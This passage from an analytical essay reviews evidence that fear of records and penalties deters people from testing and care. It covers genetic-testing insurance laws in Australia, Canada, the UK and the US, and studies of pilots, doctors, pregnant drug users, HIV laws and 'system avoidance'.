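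Canada's Genetic Non-Discrimination Act of 2017 covers every kind of insurance. The People's Law School's *Does my insurer have the right to see my genetic test results?* explains that an insurer commits a crime if it requires a customer to take a genetic test or share results to get cover. Researchers at McGill University studied how the act affected life insurance practices and concluded that it still falls short (*McGill study finds that some Canadians may still be at risk*, 2024).

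Under an agreement with the government, insurers in the United Kingdom do not use predictive genetic results, with one exception. Muller and colleagues describe how insurers may ask for a Huntington's disease result when an applicant wants more than £500,000 of life cover. The threshold leaves most families free to buy ordinary cover, and it stops someone who knows they will develop the disease from hiding the result to buy a very large policy.

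### Australia's move from a moratorium to a ban

Australian life insurers adopted a similar limit in July 2019, when they agreed to a moratorium on asking for genetic results unless an applicant wanted more than A$500,000 of death or permanent disability cover, A$200,000 of critical illness cover, or A$4,000 a month of income protection. The industry wrote and enforced the rule itself. Monash University researchers with public funding to monitor it reported in June 2023 that it was inadequate.

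In September 2024 the government announced a total ban. Parliament passed it on 1 April 2026, and it came into force on 8 October. According to Regulation Tomorrow (2026), a legal news site, life insurers may not ask for "protected genetic information" or use it to decide whether to offer a policy and on what terms. The term covers test results and whether the applicant or a genetic relative has had a genetic test, plans to have one or has been advised to. Insurers also may not encourage an applicant to take a test or request a complete medical file that might contain such information. They remain liable if they hand the work to another company.

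An insurer that breaks the rule commits an offence even if it did not intend to, and can be fined up to 60 penalty units, the standard amounts Australian law uses to set fines. It can also face a civil penalty of up to 5,000 units. Cueto (2026), in *Genetic testing ban for life insurers now in force*, puts the maximum civil penalty at A$1.65 million, which implies A$330 a unit and a maximum fine of about A$19,800 for the offence. The financial regulator can also issue smaller penalties without going to court. The Australian Treasury's *Exposure Draft Explanatory Statement* (2026) justifies setting these relatively high so that insurers don't treat them as a cost of doing business.

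The ban also removes a reason to avoid testing. Applicants no longer breach any duty to the insurer by withholding a result, and a life insurer can't refuse a claim because an undiagnosed genetic predisposition existed when the policy began. The families with Lynch syndrome in Victoria had to disclose anything they learned when they applied for a new policy. Today a member of such a family could take the test and lawfully buy a policy without disclosing the result. In the borrower's calculation, H, the cost of hiding, has fallen almost to zero.

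Insurers may still consider any disease a doctor has diagnosed, along with its treatment and likely course, even if a genetic test led to the diagnosis. The Treasury's draft regulations list 14 inherited conditions to clarify what is protected. The protection covers a test result showing Lynch syndrome but not a diagnosis of colon cancer in the same person. It also covers a positive test for Huntington's disease in a healthy person, but not a diagnosis made after symptoms appear.

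Insurers may also use family history. An exception in the ban lets applicants volunteer a result and agree in writing to its use, as long as it doesn't disadvantage them. Applicants can therefore show good results and hide bad ones, as in Bardey and De Donder's model of a consent law. Suppose 100 applicants each have a parent with an inherited disease, and half of them carry the gene. Expected claims are $5,000 for a carrier and $1,000 for anyone else, so an insurer that knows only the family history charges $3,000. If 25 of the non-carriers prove that they don't have the gene, the average cost of the other 75 rises to about $3,670. If all 50 do, it reaches $5,000, and the carriers pay as much as if the insurer had seen their results. The ban protects carriers in such families only as long as many non-carriers don't prove their status.

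Some critics wanted a broader law. The Australian Human Rights Commission was concerned that insurers could infer a result from a person's medical care, according to *Chapter 2* of an Australian Senate committee report on the bill. The commission also objected that the ban does not cover existing policies unless the parties vary, extend or reinstate them. Someone who disclosed a bad result years ago and has paid a higher premium since can either keep paying it or apply again at an older age. Jane Tiller, a Monash University researcher who has studied the moratorium, called this an unfair choice for people who had done the right thing.

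The same report cites industry research from 2021, which found that about 10% of people who disclosed a genetic result got worse terms or no cover. This is one of the few figures on how often disclosure did harm. The share was presumably higher among people with bad results, since some of those who disclosed must have had good ones. The figure may also leave out people who never applied because they expected a refusal.

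### What happened to testing in the United States

The Australian ban is too recent to show an effect on testing, but US states passed their laws at different times, which allows a comparison. Miller and Tucker used a national health survey in which government interviewers asked about genetic tests for cancer risk in 2000, 2005 and 2010. Of 81,543 respondents, 0.54% had taken one. The share rose from 0.38% in 2000 to 0.66% in 2010.

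Simply comparing states with and without a law would be misleading, because a state with many research hospitals might have more testing whatever its laws. Miller and Tucker therefore used state fixed effects, which remove permanent differences between states, and year fixed effects, which remove changes that affected the whole country. If testing rose from 0.4% to 0.7% in states that passed a law between two waves, and from 0.5% to 0.6% in states whose laws stayed the same, the estimated effect of the law would be the difference between the two rises, 0.2 percentage points. They also adjusted for each person's age, sex, race, insurance and family history of cancer, and for state income and insurance coverage.

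The table shows the estimates in their 2015 draft. The last column gives the 95% confidence interval calculated from the standard errors, as a percentage of the average testing rate.

| Type of law | Change in testing rate | Change relative to the average | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informed consent | −0.45 points | −83% | −131% to −36% |
| Redisclosure of genetic data | +0.37 points | +69% | +10% to +127% |
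| Anti-discrimination | +0.084 points | +16% | −35% to +66% |
| Disclosure of health data in general | +0.30 points | +56% | +26% to +85% |

MIT News' *How privacy policies affect genetic testing* reports an 83% rise from laws that give patients control and a 69% fall from consent laws, the two largest relative effects. The draft has these percentages swapped. It ties the 83% to consent laws, which matches its other figures, because 0.45 is 83% of 0.54. *Privacy Protection, Personalized Medicine, and Genetic Testing*, the version published in *Management Science*, gives the same directions in its abstract but no figures. The estimates may have changed before publication, but it would be a strange coincidence for the same two numbers to swap places, so a mistake in the MIT News summary seems more likely.

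### Consent and control

At face value, a consent law would cut testing in an average state from 0.54% to 0.09%. The model adds and subtracts percentage points with no floor at zero, so part of the interval lies below −100%, which is impossible. A version with a floor gave results of the same sign and significance, so the direction is more believable than the size. The direction also matches the study in Victoria, where refusals rose from 19% to 49% once the researchers began to warn people about insurance. The published abstract describes consent laws as requiring that people be notified of privacy risks.

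Hospitals may account for some of the fall in testing. In annual hospital surveys from 2003 to 2010, Miller and Tucker found that consent laws lowered the share of hospital systems offering genetic tests by 1.6 percentage points, about a tenth of the average. Complying with the law costs money, and hospitals may also have expected less demand. If testing fell in proportion to the number of places offering it, this would explain a drop of about 10%. The rest of the 83% fall would have to come from patients, doctors or error in the estimate.

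The apparent benefit of redisclosure laws depends on which other laws the model includes. When Miller and Tucker examined redisclosure laws on their own, the estimated effect was almost zero (0.006 points). It grew to 0.37 points only when they accounted for the other laws. They explain that states with redisclosure laws often had consent laws too, which would have masked the benefit. That is reasonable, but it means that the estimates for the two kinds of law depend on each other. In a state that passed both, the estimates nearly cancel out, leaving a fall of 0.08 points.

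General health privacy laws, which limit the disclosure of any medical information, had a positive effect both alone and alongside the others. They were also associated with a rise of 2.4 percentage points in HIV testing, which is expected if patients care about where their records go. But hospital systems in states that passed them also became 5.9 percentage points more likely to offer genetic tests. It is not obvious why a privacy law would do that, and Miller and Tucker suggest that redisclosure laws could make testing less attractive to hospitals by stopping them from selling the data. States that passed health privacy laws may already have been expanding their medical services.

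Several checks support the view that the genetic laws themselves had an effect. The laws had no significant relationship with HIV tests or flu vaccinations, which would also have changed if people in those states had become more or less interested in preventive care. Among respondents who had heard of genetic testing, of whom 1.4% had taken a test, the estimated effect of consent laws was more than twice as large, at −1.1 points. The effect was also larger for people who thought their risk of cancer was above average. There was no clear effect on people who had already had one of the relevant cancers, and who therefore had less left to hide, as the counsellors surveyed by Cherny and colleagues seemed to recognise.

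The estimated effect of consent laws was much larger among people who guard their medical privacy. Miller and Tucker identified 2,993 respondents who had refused to answer a question about HIV testing or had not given their full name when they took an HIV test. In this group, a consent law lowered genetic testing by 4.6 percentage points, compared with 0.31 points for everyone else. We would expect this if the warning worked by reminding people of a danger they already cared about. But a drop that large is possible only if more than 4.6% of the group would otherwise have taken a test, over eight times the average rate, so the estimate is probably too high.

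### Why the missing effect proves little

For predictors, the most relevant estimate is the one for anti-discrimination laws, because banning the use of certain records is the most obvious way to stop a predictor from penalising people for seeking help. Miller and Tucker found no detectable effect, but the interval in the table runs from a 35% fall in testing to a 66% rise. With a standard error of 0.14 points, a law that raised testing by half would have had only about an even chance of producing a statistically significant result. The study rules out a doubling of testing but not a substantial increase.

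The survey is large, but only about 440 people in it had taken a test. That is an average of about three people per state in each of the three waves, counting the District of Columbia as a state. One tested person more or fewer would change a state's rate by about a third. 89% of respondents lived in a state and year with an anti-discrimination law, so the comparison depends on the few states that adopted one between 2000 and 2010.

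Three waves are also too few to show whether testing was already growing faster in those states before the law. Miller and Tucker instead checked whether states with more discrimination complaints under GINA were more likely to have passed genetic laws, and found no relationship. This is some reassurance that the laws did not simply follow public concern, though the complaints date from 2010 to 2012, after the states had acted.

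GINA is even harder to evaluate, because it covered the whole country at once. If testing rose between 2005 and 2010, the cause could have been GINA, cheaper tests or news about breast cancer genes, and a year fixed effect removes all three. The only comparison left is between states that already had similar laws and states for which GINA was new, and the second group is small. Miller and Tucker made this comparison by treating every state as having an anti-discrimination law in 2010. The estimate became −0.20 points, with an interval of roughly −0.55 to +0.15, which is too wide to show much about the act's effect. The regulations for employers took effect only in January 2011, after the last wave.

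The study also describes a time when few people took genetic tests. *Trends in awareness and uptake of genetic testing among the United States population* reports that awareness rose from 36.6% in 2011 to 81.7% in 2022, and uptake from 21.4% in 2020 to 35.6% in 2022. These figures presumably include home tests, such as ancestry tests. Tucker told MIT News that the study's results apply to hospital patients who have formal counselling before testing, and that people who buy home tests may have different views about privacy.

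Australia's ban, like GINA, started everywhere on one day, which makes its effect hard to isolate. Researchers could compare predictive tests on healthy people, which the ban protects, with tests to explain an illness, which affect insurance much less because the insurer can use the diagnosis anyway. If predictive testing grows faster than diagnostic testing after October 2026, the ban is a plausible cause.

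### Four explanations for a small effect

If anti-discrimination laws really did little, Miller and Tucker suggest several possible reasons.

Patients may not know about the laws. *Awareness, knowledge, perceptions, and attitudes towards genetic testing for cancer risk* reports two US surveys, from 2009 and 2010, in which more than half of women at raised risk of hereditary breast or ovarian cancer, and more than half of family doctors, had not heard of GINA. In Green and colleagues' 2014 survey, 79% were unfamiliar with it, which suggests that little had changed. State laws are probably even less familiar. Among the US genetic counsellors surveyed by Cherny and colleagues, 59% agreed that they knew where to find information about their own state's law, while 88% of all the counsellors in the study knew where to look for national law.

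Canadian women knew a little more, at least about rules for employers. In *Risk-Stratified Approach to Breast Cancer Screening in Canada*, 51% of answers to statements about the law were right, 25% were wrong and the rest were "don't know". The share of right answers ranged from 83% on whether employers need consent to see health records to 17% on whether an employer might care about a woman's risk of breast cancer. *Genetic discrimination in insurance and employment based on personalized risk stratification* covered 3,055 women in Ontario and Quebec, who had little confidence that the legal system would protect them from discrimination by life insurers.

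Patients' ignorance of the law cannot fully explain these results, because patients are unlikely to know more about redisclosure laws than about anti-discrimination laws. If redisclosure laws did increase testing, patients may have learned of them at the hospital, for example from a form asking whether the laboratory could share the result. The hospital has no similar reason to mention a law that restricts what insurers do with data.

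The laws may also be too narrow, since a law about health insurance does not help a woman who is worried about life insurance. Miller and Tucker found no significant effect when they looked separately at laws on health insurance, long-term care insurance and employment, but each of these estimates rests on even fewer changes in the law than their combined estimate. Florida's 2020 law would be a better test, because it covers life insurance and neighbouring states can serve as a comparison. Canada's act is broader still, but research on it has focused on insurers' practices and women's knowledge rather than on how many people get tested.

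Another possibility is that people who feared insurers were already hiding tests by paying for them themselves, so a ban changed how they paid but not how many took a test. A survey that counts tests cannot detect this. *Study protocol*, the plan for monitoring the Australian moratorium, describes evidence that points this way. In 2000, US researchers asked genetic counsellors how they would behave if they were at risk of an inherited cancer. A repeat of the survey in 2014, after GINA, found counsellors more comfortable about giving personal details when taking a test. Counsellors know the law far better than patients do, and much else changed over those 14 years, but a law could well bring secret tests into the open without adding new ones. That would still be a benefit, because doctors can act only on results they can see. But if people could easily hide their results, redisclosure laws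 should have made no difference either.

Finally, insurers may have become less willing to pay for tests whose results they could not use, which would cancel out any gain in patients' confidence. The survey offers little evidence on this. In a later book chapter, Miller and Tucker say they were surprised that the type of insurance people had was not significantly related to testing. People without insurance were slightly less likely to take a test, so cost probably matters, but that does not show that insurers stopped covering tests in response to the laws.

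### Fears that outlasted the moratorium

The Australian moratorium did not end people's worries, although it covered life insurance, the main gap in GINA. Most of the people Tiller and colleagues surveyed after it began had never heard of it. In 2025, six years into the moratorium, a person with several inherited conditions told the Senate committee that they had decided against testing because of insurance.

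People who did know about it had reasons to doubt it. A couple with a large mortgage might need more than A$500,000 of cover, and insurers could then ask for their results. The promise was also voluntary, so insurers could presumably withdraw it, but a test result is permanent. A 25-year-old who takes a test now may not apply for life insurance until she is 40, so she has to guess what the rules will be in 15 years. A statute is harder to undo, though Parliament can amend it and has already scheduled a review after five years.

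A ban on using counselling records in credit scoring would probably face the same problems. Most borrowers would not hear of it, and those who did would have to trust lenders to obey it. But the loss they feared would come sooner, so they would not have to predict the rules as far ahead.

### The insurers' objection

Insurers argue that bans on their use of genetic information cause adverse selection. In Advisor.ca's *Insurers lose genetic testing fight*, Stephen Frank of the Canadian Life and Health Insurance Association said this would raise costs for everyone and, as genetic tests spread, could price ordinary Canadians out of the market. A representative of the American Council of Life Insurers makes a similar argument in InsuranceNewsNet's *State genetic information bans not necessary, life insurance lobbyists say*, saying a foundation of the business is that insurers know what the applicant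 knows. Australian financial advisers told the Senate committee that the ban puts no limit on how much cover someone with a bad result can buy.

An economist who has studied adverse selection for over 30 years argues in the University of Guelph's *Why Insurers Are Wrong About Canada’s Genetic Non-Discrimination Law* (2017) that it would cause serious trouble only if a significant share of applicants knew they carried genes for fatal or expensive diseases and bought substantially more cover than other people. An invented example shows how these two conditions combine. Suppose people with a bad result cost an insurer five times as much per dollar of cover as everyone else, and a ban forces the insurer to charge everybody the same price. The table shows how much more other customers pay than if the insurer could charge the two groups separately.

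| Applicants who know of a bad result | They buy the same cover as others | They buy three times as much |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.4% more | 1.2% more |
| 1 in 50 | 8% more | 23% more |

The left-hand column shows only a transfer from lucky customers to unlucky ones, which many supporters of a ban would accept. The right-hand column includes adverse selection. If the higher price drives away some low-risk customers, the average cost of those who remain goes up and the insurer has to raise the price again.

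Limits on how insurers set prices can destroy a market. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *The Potential Economic Impact of a Ban* gives the example of private health insurers in Australia that could not charge older customers more. Older people, who claim more often, found the price attractive, while younger and healthier people left for public insurance, and the private plan was no longer viable. Everyone knows their own age and most people grow old, but the same research, from 2012, argues that too few people had relevant genetic results to cause a similar problem.

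People with very bad results do buy more insurance. Oster, Shoulson, Dorsey and another colleague found in 2010 that people who carried the Huntington's gene were up to five times as likely as the general population to own long-term care insurance. Because the disease is rare, they belong in the top row of the table, where even a strong reaction raises prices by about 1%. A common gene with equally serious consequences would raise prices more, but most common variants change a person's risk much less.

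The counterargument that few people have had tests dates from 2012 and 2017, and it becomes weaker each year. Uptake in the United States rose by two-thirds between 2020 and 2022. A ban that succeeds in encouraging tests also increases the number of applicants who know more about their risk than their insurer does. The UK threshold and the old Australian limits addressed this by letting insurers see the results of people who wanted unusually large policies, but this gave those people a reason to avoid the test. Australia has given up that safeguard, so the review in five years will have to examine whether people with bad results have been buying much larger policies.

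### Insuring against the result itself

In 1994 the economist Alexander Tabarrok, whom Miller and Tucker cite, proposed another solution, called genetic insurance. A person buys a policy before taking a genetic test, and it pays out if the result is bad. Life or health insurers can then use the result, which prevents adverse selection, and the payout covers the person's higher premium.

In Bardey and De Donder's example, the test replaces a certain premium of $7,500 with a 30% chance of paying $18,000 and a 70% chance of paying $3,000. A genetic insurance policy that pays $15,000 after a bad result would cost $4,500 at a fair price (30% of $15,000). Someone with a good result then pays $3,000 plus $4,500, and someone with a bad result pays $18,000 plus $4,500 minus the $15,000 payout. Both pay $7,500, the same as without the test. Because this removes the financial risk, even a precaution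 of small value becomes a reason to get tested.

People have to buy the policy before they know anything about their risk. The child of a parent with Huntington's disease already has a 50% chance of a bad result, so the fair price would be $7,500 instead of $4,500, and much of the bad luck has already happened. People who had tested secretly could also buy a policy once they knew it would pay out, so adverse selection would move to the new market instead of ending. Tabarrok proposed making the purchase compulsory before a test. But that adds a $4,500 bill just as a hesitant patient is deciding whether to take the test, and home tests make the requirement easy to avoid.

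## Studies of pilots, doctors and others whose treatment can count against them

A counselling record, unlike a genetic test result, shows that a person sought treatment and not just what may happen to them later. The closest evidence on treatment comes from institutions where officials, rather than models, can hold it against people. Pilots and doctors often say that fear for their licences makes them avoid care or hesitate to seek it. Studies of pregnancy, HIV and policing come closer to measuring what people did, but leave more doubt about whether fear of a record was the reason.

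### Pilots

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires pilots to hold a medical certificate. According to the FAA, airline pilots see a medical examiner every six months to five years, depending on their age and the flying they do. In its *Guide for Aviation Medical Examiners*, the FAA asks applicants to list their visits to doctors, psychologists and clinical social workers in the last three years. They need to list counselling only if it concerns their own substance abuse or psychiatric condition, so they can leave out ordinary marriage counselling, which CompuCredit's model allegedly counted against customers.

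The physician William Hoffman and his colleagues surveyed 3,765 US pilots for a paper published in 2022, then compared them with 1,405 Canadian pilots in *Multinational comparison study of aircraft pilot healthcare avoidance behaviour* (Hoffman, Patel and colleagues, 2023). They report that 56% of the US pilots and 55% of the Canadians had at some time avoided healthcare because they feared losing permission to fly. After adjusting for age, gender and type of pilot, they found that the US pilots had 1.22 times the Canadians' odds of having done so.

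These surveys define avoiding healthcare broadly. The FAA (2022) described four kinds to its medical examiners: seeking informal care, such as a web search or a chat with a friend who is a doctor; discounting symptoms; withholding information from the examiner; and taking prescription drugs without reporting them. The last two are concealment, and a pilot who does either may still have received proper care.

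In the US survey, 26.8% of respondents had withheld or misrepresented information and 7% had not reported a prescription, according to Practical Neurology's *airline pilots may hide medical problems according to new research study*. About 15% of civilian pilots had flown with a new symptom that they thought a doctor should evaluate, Air & Space Forces Magazine reports. *Self-Reported Health Care Avoidance Behavior in U.S. Military Pilots* gives higher rates for 264 military pilots, of whom 42.5% had withheld information, 33.7% had flown with such a symptom and 11.4% had hidden a prescription. The most common behaviour among the military pilots was seeking informal care (55.5%), which can mean not seeing a doctor at all or asking one off the record.

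The 56% figure covers a pilot's whole history, so a pilot who once looked up a rash online instead of making an appointment could count. The figure of 77% for genetic counsellors who had ever seen a patient refuse a test over life insurance has the same weakness. The researchers recruited pilots through social media and US Air Force clinics, and those who had had trouble with their certificates had more reason to respond. The surveys also do not show how many pilots went without care that would have helped them.

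Among the civilian pilots surveyed, 66% of those who fly for pay reported some avoidance of health care, compared with 44% of those who do not. This is consistent with people avoiding care when they have more to lose, since professional pilots could lose their salary. But professionals may also have more medical examinations, and so more occasions to hide something.

The FAA says it denies a certificate to only about 0.1% of applicants who disclose health issues, but even a chance that small can deter pilots when the loss would be very large. Suppose a captain would lose $3 million in future pay along with her certificate. Her expected loss at a 0.1% chance is $3,000, so she would skip counselling worth $1,500 to her even though she has estimated the risk correctly. Correcting false beliefs about the risk, as one might correct the rumour that credit counselling lowers a FICO score, may therefore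 not be enough to get pilots to seek help.

The average is also a poor guide to her risk. An applicant with severe depression presumably faces worse odds than one with hay fever, and the average may leave out pilots who disclosed nothing because they expected a denial. Denial is also not the only risk. Hoffman, who is also an FAA medical examiner, told Fox News (*Pilots find it difficult to reach out for health treatment*) that getting a suspended certificate back can be slow and expensive.

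The FAA has been relaxing its rules. AOPA's *FAA updates mental health certification guidance* describes one revision, which lets examiners certify a pilot with up to two past mental health diagnoses without sending the case to the FAA. Among other conditions, the pilot must have taken no mental health medication for two years. This still favours pilots who went untreated, because those who took an antidepressant and recovered must wait two years after stopping it. Pilots on some antidepressants can be certified through a special issuance, but that route is slower.

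The FAA went further in 2026 with a policy that encourages pilots and air traffic controllers to seek counselling early. The policy directs examiners to consider the underlying condition and its severity, not the fact that someone had counselling. NBAA, a trade association for business aviation, welcomed it (NBAA, 2026). An FAA committee had recommended reforms in this area, and its first task was to identify what stops pilots and others from reporting mental health problems (FAA, *Mental Health ARC Final Report*).

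In the invented example of the 1,000 borrowers, this would be like a lender looking at who had lost a job instead of who had paid a counsellor. The FAA can do this because an examiner meets the pilot and can ask the therapist for a summary of the diagnosis. However, AVweb's *FAA Adds Mental Health Counseling Guidance To AME Guide* reports that the new material leaves the certification framework unchanged and that psychiatric medication is still generally disqualifying. Pilots must still report therapy for a psychiatric condition, though only at their next application, according to the FAA's *Therapy Psychotherapy And Counseling FAQs For Pilots And ATCS*. The policy is only a few months old, so repeating Hoffman's survey would help show whether pilots believe it.

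In *Mental health of airline pilots in France*, a survey of 1,220 pilots, 28.3% did not want to tell their examiner about psychological symptoms for fear of losing their certificate. If a procedure guaranteed no effect on their careers, 54% said they would report them. The guarantee was hypothetical, so this is evidence of what pilots intend to do. Nearly half did not say they would report symptoms even with the guarantee, perhaps because they would not trust it or because they had no symptoms.

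Pilots know more clearly than bank customers what can count against them. They can see on the form what they have to report, and to hide a visit they must leave out something it asks for. They are less certain how an examiner will judge a diagnosis, and that part of their fear is more like fear of a score. But the high rates of avoidance in these surveys come from people who know the rule well and have a career at stake, so a lender should expect much less avoidance from customers who have heard only a rumour.

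### Doctors

US doctors need a state licence, and the application forms differ in what they ask about mental health. *Medical Licensure Questions and Physician Reluctance to Seek Care for Mental Health* (Dyrbye et al., 2017) used these differences as a natural comparison. The researchers collected the initial application forms of all 50 states and the District of Columbia, and 48 of the 51 renewal forms. Only a third of states used initial and renewal forms that either asked just whether a mental health condition currently impaired the doctor or did not ask about mental health at all.

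The researchers combined the forms with a 2014 survey of 5,829 doctors. Nearly 40% said they would be reluctant to seek formal care for a mental health condition because they were concerned about their licence. Doctors in states where both forms contained broader questions had 1.21 times the odds of being reluctant (95% interval 1.07 to 1.37). If 37% of doctors were reluctant in the states with narrow questions, about 42% would be reluctant in the states with broad ones.

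The wording of the form accounts for perhaps five percentage points of doctors' reluctance, most of which exists even where the state asks little. Doctors there may not know what their state's form asks, or may expect to move to another state. The comparison could understate the effect of the wording, because the researchers collected the forms two years after the survey and some states may have changed them by then. It could also overstate the effect, because states with narrow questions may differ in other ways, such as having more doctors who are comfortable with psychiatry.

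The survey by Dyrbye and colleagues measured reluctance to seek care, not whether doctors avoided it. *An exploration of medical student attitudes towards disclosure of mental illness*, a study of students in New Mexico, cites evidence that doctors in states that ask about past conditions are less likely to use recommended mental health services. The survey can't support a claim that strong, since someone who is reluctant may still seek care.

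If licensing questions about mental health make doctors reluctant to seek care, that reluctance should fall in states that narrow the questions. A good test would survey doctors before and after the change and compare them with doctors in states whose forms stayed the same. *Stigma and barriers to seeking mental health care among emergency department providers* offers weaker evidence. More than half of the trainee doctors surveyed named the licensing process as a barrier, despite efforts by medical organisations to remove punitive questions. This shows that the fear persists, but without an earlier figure for comparison, it does not show that the reforms failed.

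The interviews in the same study suggest why. A senior physician assistant said that clinicians are asked about mental health care when they apply for a state licence and again when a hospital checks their credentials, often next to questions about crimes. An intern described a belief among medical students that counselling could harm an application for a training post. A state board that rewrites its form changes only the licensing decision. The students' fear most resembles fear of a score, because it rests on what other students believe and not on a form that anyone has read.

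### Drug use in pregnancy

Some US states treat drug use during pregnancy as a crime, as child abuse or neglect, or as grounds for committing a woman to treatment against her will. Between 2000 and 2015, the number of states with these policies rose from 12 to 25. The policies punish drug use, not treatment, but a woman who sees a doctor risks revealing her drug use. According to *Maternal Substance Use*, punitive laws can leave patients unwilling to disclose drug use and doctors unwilling to learn about it.

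Faherty, Kranz and colleagues (2019), in *Association of Punitive and Reporting State Policies Related to Substance Use*, examined hospital records of 4.57 million births in eight states between 2003 and 2014. They counted newborns with neonatal abstinence syndrome, which is withdrawal after exposure to drugs, usually opioids, in the womb. They expected punitive policies to raise the number by keeping women away from prenatal care and addiction treatment, as earlier studies had found. Like Miller and Tucker, they compared changes across states, and they adjusted for factors such as the mother's insurance and local unemployment.

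The table shows the number of affected newborns per 10,000 births. The second row comes from the study's raw counts.

| | No punitive policy | First full year of the policy | Later years |
|---|---|---|---|
| After adjustment | 46 | 57 | 60 |
| Before adjustment | 53 | 22 | 53 |

After adjustment, the rate was about 30% higher in states where a punitive policy had been in force for more than a year. The raw figures show no such rise, presumably because the states that adopted policies in this period either started with low rates or acted before the opioid crisis peaked. Comparing each state with its own past is the right way to deal with this, but the finding depends entirely on that adjustment.

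It also holds only if the adopting states were not already on a worse path. State legislators may pass a punitive law because they see more newborns in withdrawal, in which case the rate would have kept rising without it. The study has a similar problem with treatment programmes for pregnant women. Counties with a programme had 1.38 times the odds of neonatal withdrawal, and Faherty and colleagues suspect that the programmes had opened where the need was greatest. The margins of error are probably too narrow as well, because the study covers only eight states.

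Faherty and colleagues separately analysed laws that require doctors to report suspected drug use to the authorities, and found no significant effect. They argue that if the punitive laws had only made hospitals more alert to the condition, the reporting laws would have raised the count too. But the estimates are too imprecise to support that comparison. The estimated effect of the reporting laws in later years was a 13% rise in the odds, with an interval from a 4% fall to a 34% rise. The 33% rise in odds for punitive policies lies just inside that interval, so the two kinds of law may have had similar effects.

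If the null result were firmer, it would matter for predictive AI, because a reporting law works much like an automatic data feed. It would suggest that people care less about where a record goes than about what happens to them afterwards.

The study did not measure whether women avoided care, and withdrawal in newborns is an ambiguous substitute because the medicines doctors prescribe for opioid addiction can also cause it. A law that frightened women away from this treatment could therefore reduce cases of withdrawal while leaving the women worse off. The same ambiguity appears in national figures. *Prenatal Substance Exposure and Neonatal Abstinence Syndrome* covers births under Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes. Between 2016 and 2020, recorded withdrawal fell in these births while recorded drug exposure before birth rose. The researchers suggest that other drugs,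 which do not cause withdrawal in newborns, were replacing opioids.

A pregnant woman who uses drugs usually knows that it is against the rules, but not whether a particular doctor will report her, much as a borrower may be unable to tell whether a payment will reach the model. She could lose far more than the borrower, though, and avoiding prenatal care hides her drug use only until the birth, when hospital staff may notice the baby's symptoms, whereas a borrower who avoids a counsellor never has to reveal anything.

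### HIV

Some laws make it a crime for people with HIV to expose a partner without disclosing that they have the virus. Like the duty to tell insurers about a genetic test, these laws give people a reason not to get tested, but here the risk is prosecution.

In theory, the law should deter the people who most need testing. Someone who is almost sure that he does not have HIV expects to lose nothing by taking a test, because only a positive result exposes him to prosecution. Someone who suspects that he has it has more to fear, but he is also the one who would benefit most from treatment and is most likely to infect others. This differs from the models of borrowers with mild and severe problems, which did not predict which group would stay away first.

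The evidence that testing actually falls is thin. *Associations between HIV testing and multilevel stigmas among gay men* compares nine US urban areas and finds that men who have sex with men were less likely to have been tested where a law specifically criminalised HIV exposure. The study measured behaviour, not just intentions. But nine areas differ in many ways, and the study also found more frequent testing in areas where men reported more social stigma, the reverse of what one would expect. The researchers suggest that men in those areas may be more open about their sexuality. Differences like that could also create or exaggerate an apparent effect of the law.

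A review of Canadian research, *The impact of criminalization of HIV non-disclosure on the healthcare engagement*, covers 20 articles from 16 studies. In interviews and focus groups, women living with HIV, healthcare providers and people who work with patients said that criminalising non-disclosure makes people less willing to be tested. The women had all been diagnosed, so they could only give an opinion about people who avoid testing.

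Other behaviour seems not to respond to these laws. *Prosecution of non-disclosure of HIV status*, another Canadian study, cites several US studies that found no effect on sexual behaviour, condom use or disclosure, even among people who knew about the law. It concludes that the laws can only do harm, because people with HIV who avoid testing can't get the drugs that would make them far less likely to pass it on. That follows if the laws do reduce testing. But these findings could also mean that people rarely think about the law, in which case it wouldn't affect testing either.

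### People who avoid places that keep records

The sociologist Sarah Brayne uses "system avoidance" to mean staying away from institutions that keep formal records, because the records make it easier for the authorities to find or watch a person. Unlike pilots, who have a form to read, the people she studied had to guess which organisations shared information with the police.

They had grounds for suspicion. Brayne (2014), in *Surveillance and System Avoidance*, cites an ethnographic study of a Philadelphia neighbourhood in which two police officers said officers routinely checked the names on hospital admission records when they brought someone to the emergency room. Under a programme called Operation Talon, officials lured people with outstanding warrants to food stamp offices, for example by promising a bonus, and arrested more than 10,000 of them between 1997 and 2006.

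Brayne also describes an earlier study of welfare recipients who avoided banks because they feared that officials would find something in their accounts and cut off their benefits. They avoided banks even in states that did not ask for recent bank records.

To test whether this happens on a larger scale, Brayne used a national survey of about 15,000 people aged 18 to 26. It asked whether, in the past year, they had gone without medical care they thought they needed, and whether they had a bank account and were studying or working. It also asked about volunteering and religious activities, which rarely require people to identify themselves. Brayne reasoned that if people with a police record were simply less organised or more distrustful, they would take part less in all of these.

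In one analysis, she matched people who had been arrested, convicted or imprisoned with people who had not been but seemed equally likely to be, based on their background and on behaviour such as drug use and theft. The table shows the results.

| | Arrested, convicted or imprisoned | Matched group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Went without medical care they needed | 32.1% | 28.2% | 3.9 points |
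| No bank account | 41.0% | 30.1% | 10.9 points |
| Neither studying nor working | 15.7% | 12.6% | 3.1 points |
| Did no volunteer work | 74.8% | 75.3% | −0.5 points |
| Took part in no religious group | 83.7% | 81.8% | 1.8 points |

Only the first three differences are statistically significant, which is the pattern Brayne predicted. But chance could easily explain why the gap for medical care (3.9 points, standard error 1.9) is larger than the gap for religious groups (1.8 points, standard error 1.6). The gap for bank accounts is much clearer.

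Brayne also followed the same people over time, so permanent differences between people cannot explain the results. People with no earlier arrest who were arrested, convicted or imprisoned between two rounds of the survey had 48% higher odds of going without needed care. Using a second national survey, she found 90% higher odds of being without a bank account. Volunteering and religious activity again did not change significantly. A change in circumstances could still have led to both the arrest and the missed care, although the results were similar when Brayne allowed for changes in drug and alcohol use.

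Lack of money could also explain much of this pattern, since medical care and bank accounts may cost something and volunteering usually doesn't. Brayne adjusted for education and employment, and for health insurance when she looked at medical care, but people with the same insurance can have very different savings. The figures on work are the least persuasive evidence of avoidance because employers may reject applicants with a criminal record, whereas doctors, as she points out, cannot refuse patients for that reason.

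The survey also shows that missed medical care did not rise with the seriousness of people's contact with the criminal justice system. If fear of arrest were the cause, people with the most to hide should have missed care most often. People who had only been stopped and questioned by the police had 33% higher odds of missing care than people with no police contact, the same increase as for people with a conviction. For people who had been in prison, the increase was 10% and not statistically significant. Brayne concludes that having any contact may matter more than how serious it was. That would fit a vague suspicion of institutions better than a deliberate effort to avoid arrest on a warrant.

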